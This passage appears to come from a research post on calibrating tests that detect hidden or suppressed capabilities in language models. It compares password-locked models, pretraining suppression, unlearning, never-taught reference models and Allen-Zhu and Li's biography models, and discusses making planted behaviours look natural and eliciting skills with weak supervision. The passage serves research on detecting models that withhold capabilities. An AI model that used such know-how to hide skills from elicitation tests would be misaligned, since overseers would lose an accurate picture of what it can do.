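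Moving the cut-off reduces one error but increases the other. Reporting how much data the model needs to learn a skill, compared with a meaningless rule, would be more informative. In the table, the suppressed skill needs a hundredth as much data as the meaningless rule, and the never-taught skill needs a tenth. A rule the model knew nothing about would need about as much data as the meaningless one. This comparison largely corrects for how quickly a model learns in general, but not for how simple the skill is. It also requires correct labels, so researchers could use it to study weak supervision on tasks with known answers, but a supervisor could not use it on questions that nobody can answer.

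### Better models for calibration

Researchers could reduce these errors by testing their methods on a wider range of models with known histories.

Locking a model from the start of training, as Greenblatt and colleagues do in a toy task, avoids the objection that a lock added later is shallow. *DETER* (2026) applies this idea at a larger scale, suppressing a subject throughout pretraining while the model learns everything else. It measures how much compute an adversary needs to reduce the model's error on that subject to an ordinary model's. But such methods are designed to make recovery require a lot of compute, so these models could easily be harder to unlock than any natural case. They also still contain a skill or subject that training actively suppressed.

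Roger and Greenblatt would like locked models in which the good behaviour is less salient, so that answers with and without the password don't form two sharply distinct clusters of activations. They also suggest locks that emerge from generalization instead of direct training. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes ways to measure whether a planted behaviour looks natural. Ideally, a classifier would do no better than chance at telling the altered model's written reasoning from the original's, and no one could infer the purpose of the fine-tuning from the difference in their activations. These checks would rule out tests that succeed by detecting the alteration, but the skill itself would be just as well practised.

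Withholding a skill in pretraining, as in the chess models that never saw a check, avoids the blocker. Researchers can also vary how many of the targets they keep, producing a series of models that range from never taught to fully trained. Testing this series would show how the result changes as knowledge increases, which a single cut-off hides.

It is hard to decide what counts as never taught. *Position* (2026), a paper about the term "machine unlearning", argues that the proper reference is a model that never trained on the data, even if it also lacks other abilities that depend on that data. Such a model may differ from an ordinary one in many ways besides the skill, and a test might respond to any of them. Removing some of the training targets keeps the models more alike, but leaves the withheld material in their input text. The method also requires pretraining a new model for each skill,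 which is too expensive for most large models.

Facts that a model has stored but can't extract are closer to natural latency than either of these. Allen-Zhu and Li's models are as close as anything so far to a reference case for natural latency. They certainly held the facts, and although the researchers chose the data that caused the failure, training never penalised the right answers.

They would also expose errors that suppressed models can't. Probing and relearning both worked on Kaleem's suppressed models, but here both would miss facts that are present. By varying the number and order of the biographies, researchers could make the facts gradually easier to extract and see at what point each test detects them.

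These models still represent only one cause of latency, which is that a fact is tied to the wrong context. We can learn little from them about a model that can answer correctly but repeats a common mistake. They are also small, and the facts are arbitrary, so a model can't work them out from other knowledge as it can in chess.

Each kind of model leaves something out, so the most useful calibration set would combine several kinds, as Kaleem did on a small scale with three anchors. Researchers could then see where their tests disagree.

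The right reference also differs between tests. On the scale where the never-taught model is 0 and the present model is 1, Kaleem's suppressed Qwen3 models scored between 1.3 and 3.2 for relearning, though they could hardly have known more than the model they came from. The present model already answers almost everything correctly, so further training can raise its score only a little. A suppressed or partly taught model is therefore a better upper reference for relearning.

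With a mixed set, researchers could directly test whether results from suppressed models hold for natural cases. They could choose a test's settings and cut-off using only locked, unlearned and never-taught models, then apply it unchanged to the biography models and to models that kept a few per cent of a skill's targets. The fall in the detection rate would give an estimate of s for cases that nobody suppressed, replacing the estimate taken from suppressed models.

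To learn about weak supervisors, researchers would have to repeat the trial with a weak model's labels. They could train each model in the set on correct labels, on labels with random mistakes, and on labels with the predictable mistakes of a smaller model, then measure how much of the known ability each brings out. They could also train on a meaningless rule and on irrelevant labels to measure how much of the improvement comes from fast learning or from disturbing a lock. If the models rank in the same order under weak labels as under correct ones, trials with good demonstrations would at least help predict which skills a weak supervisor can bring out.
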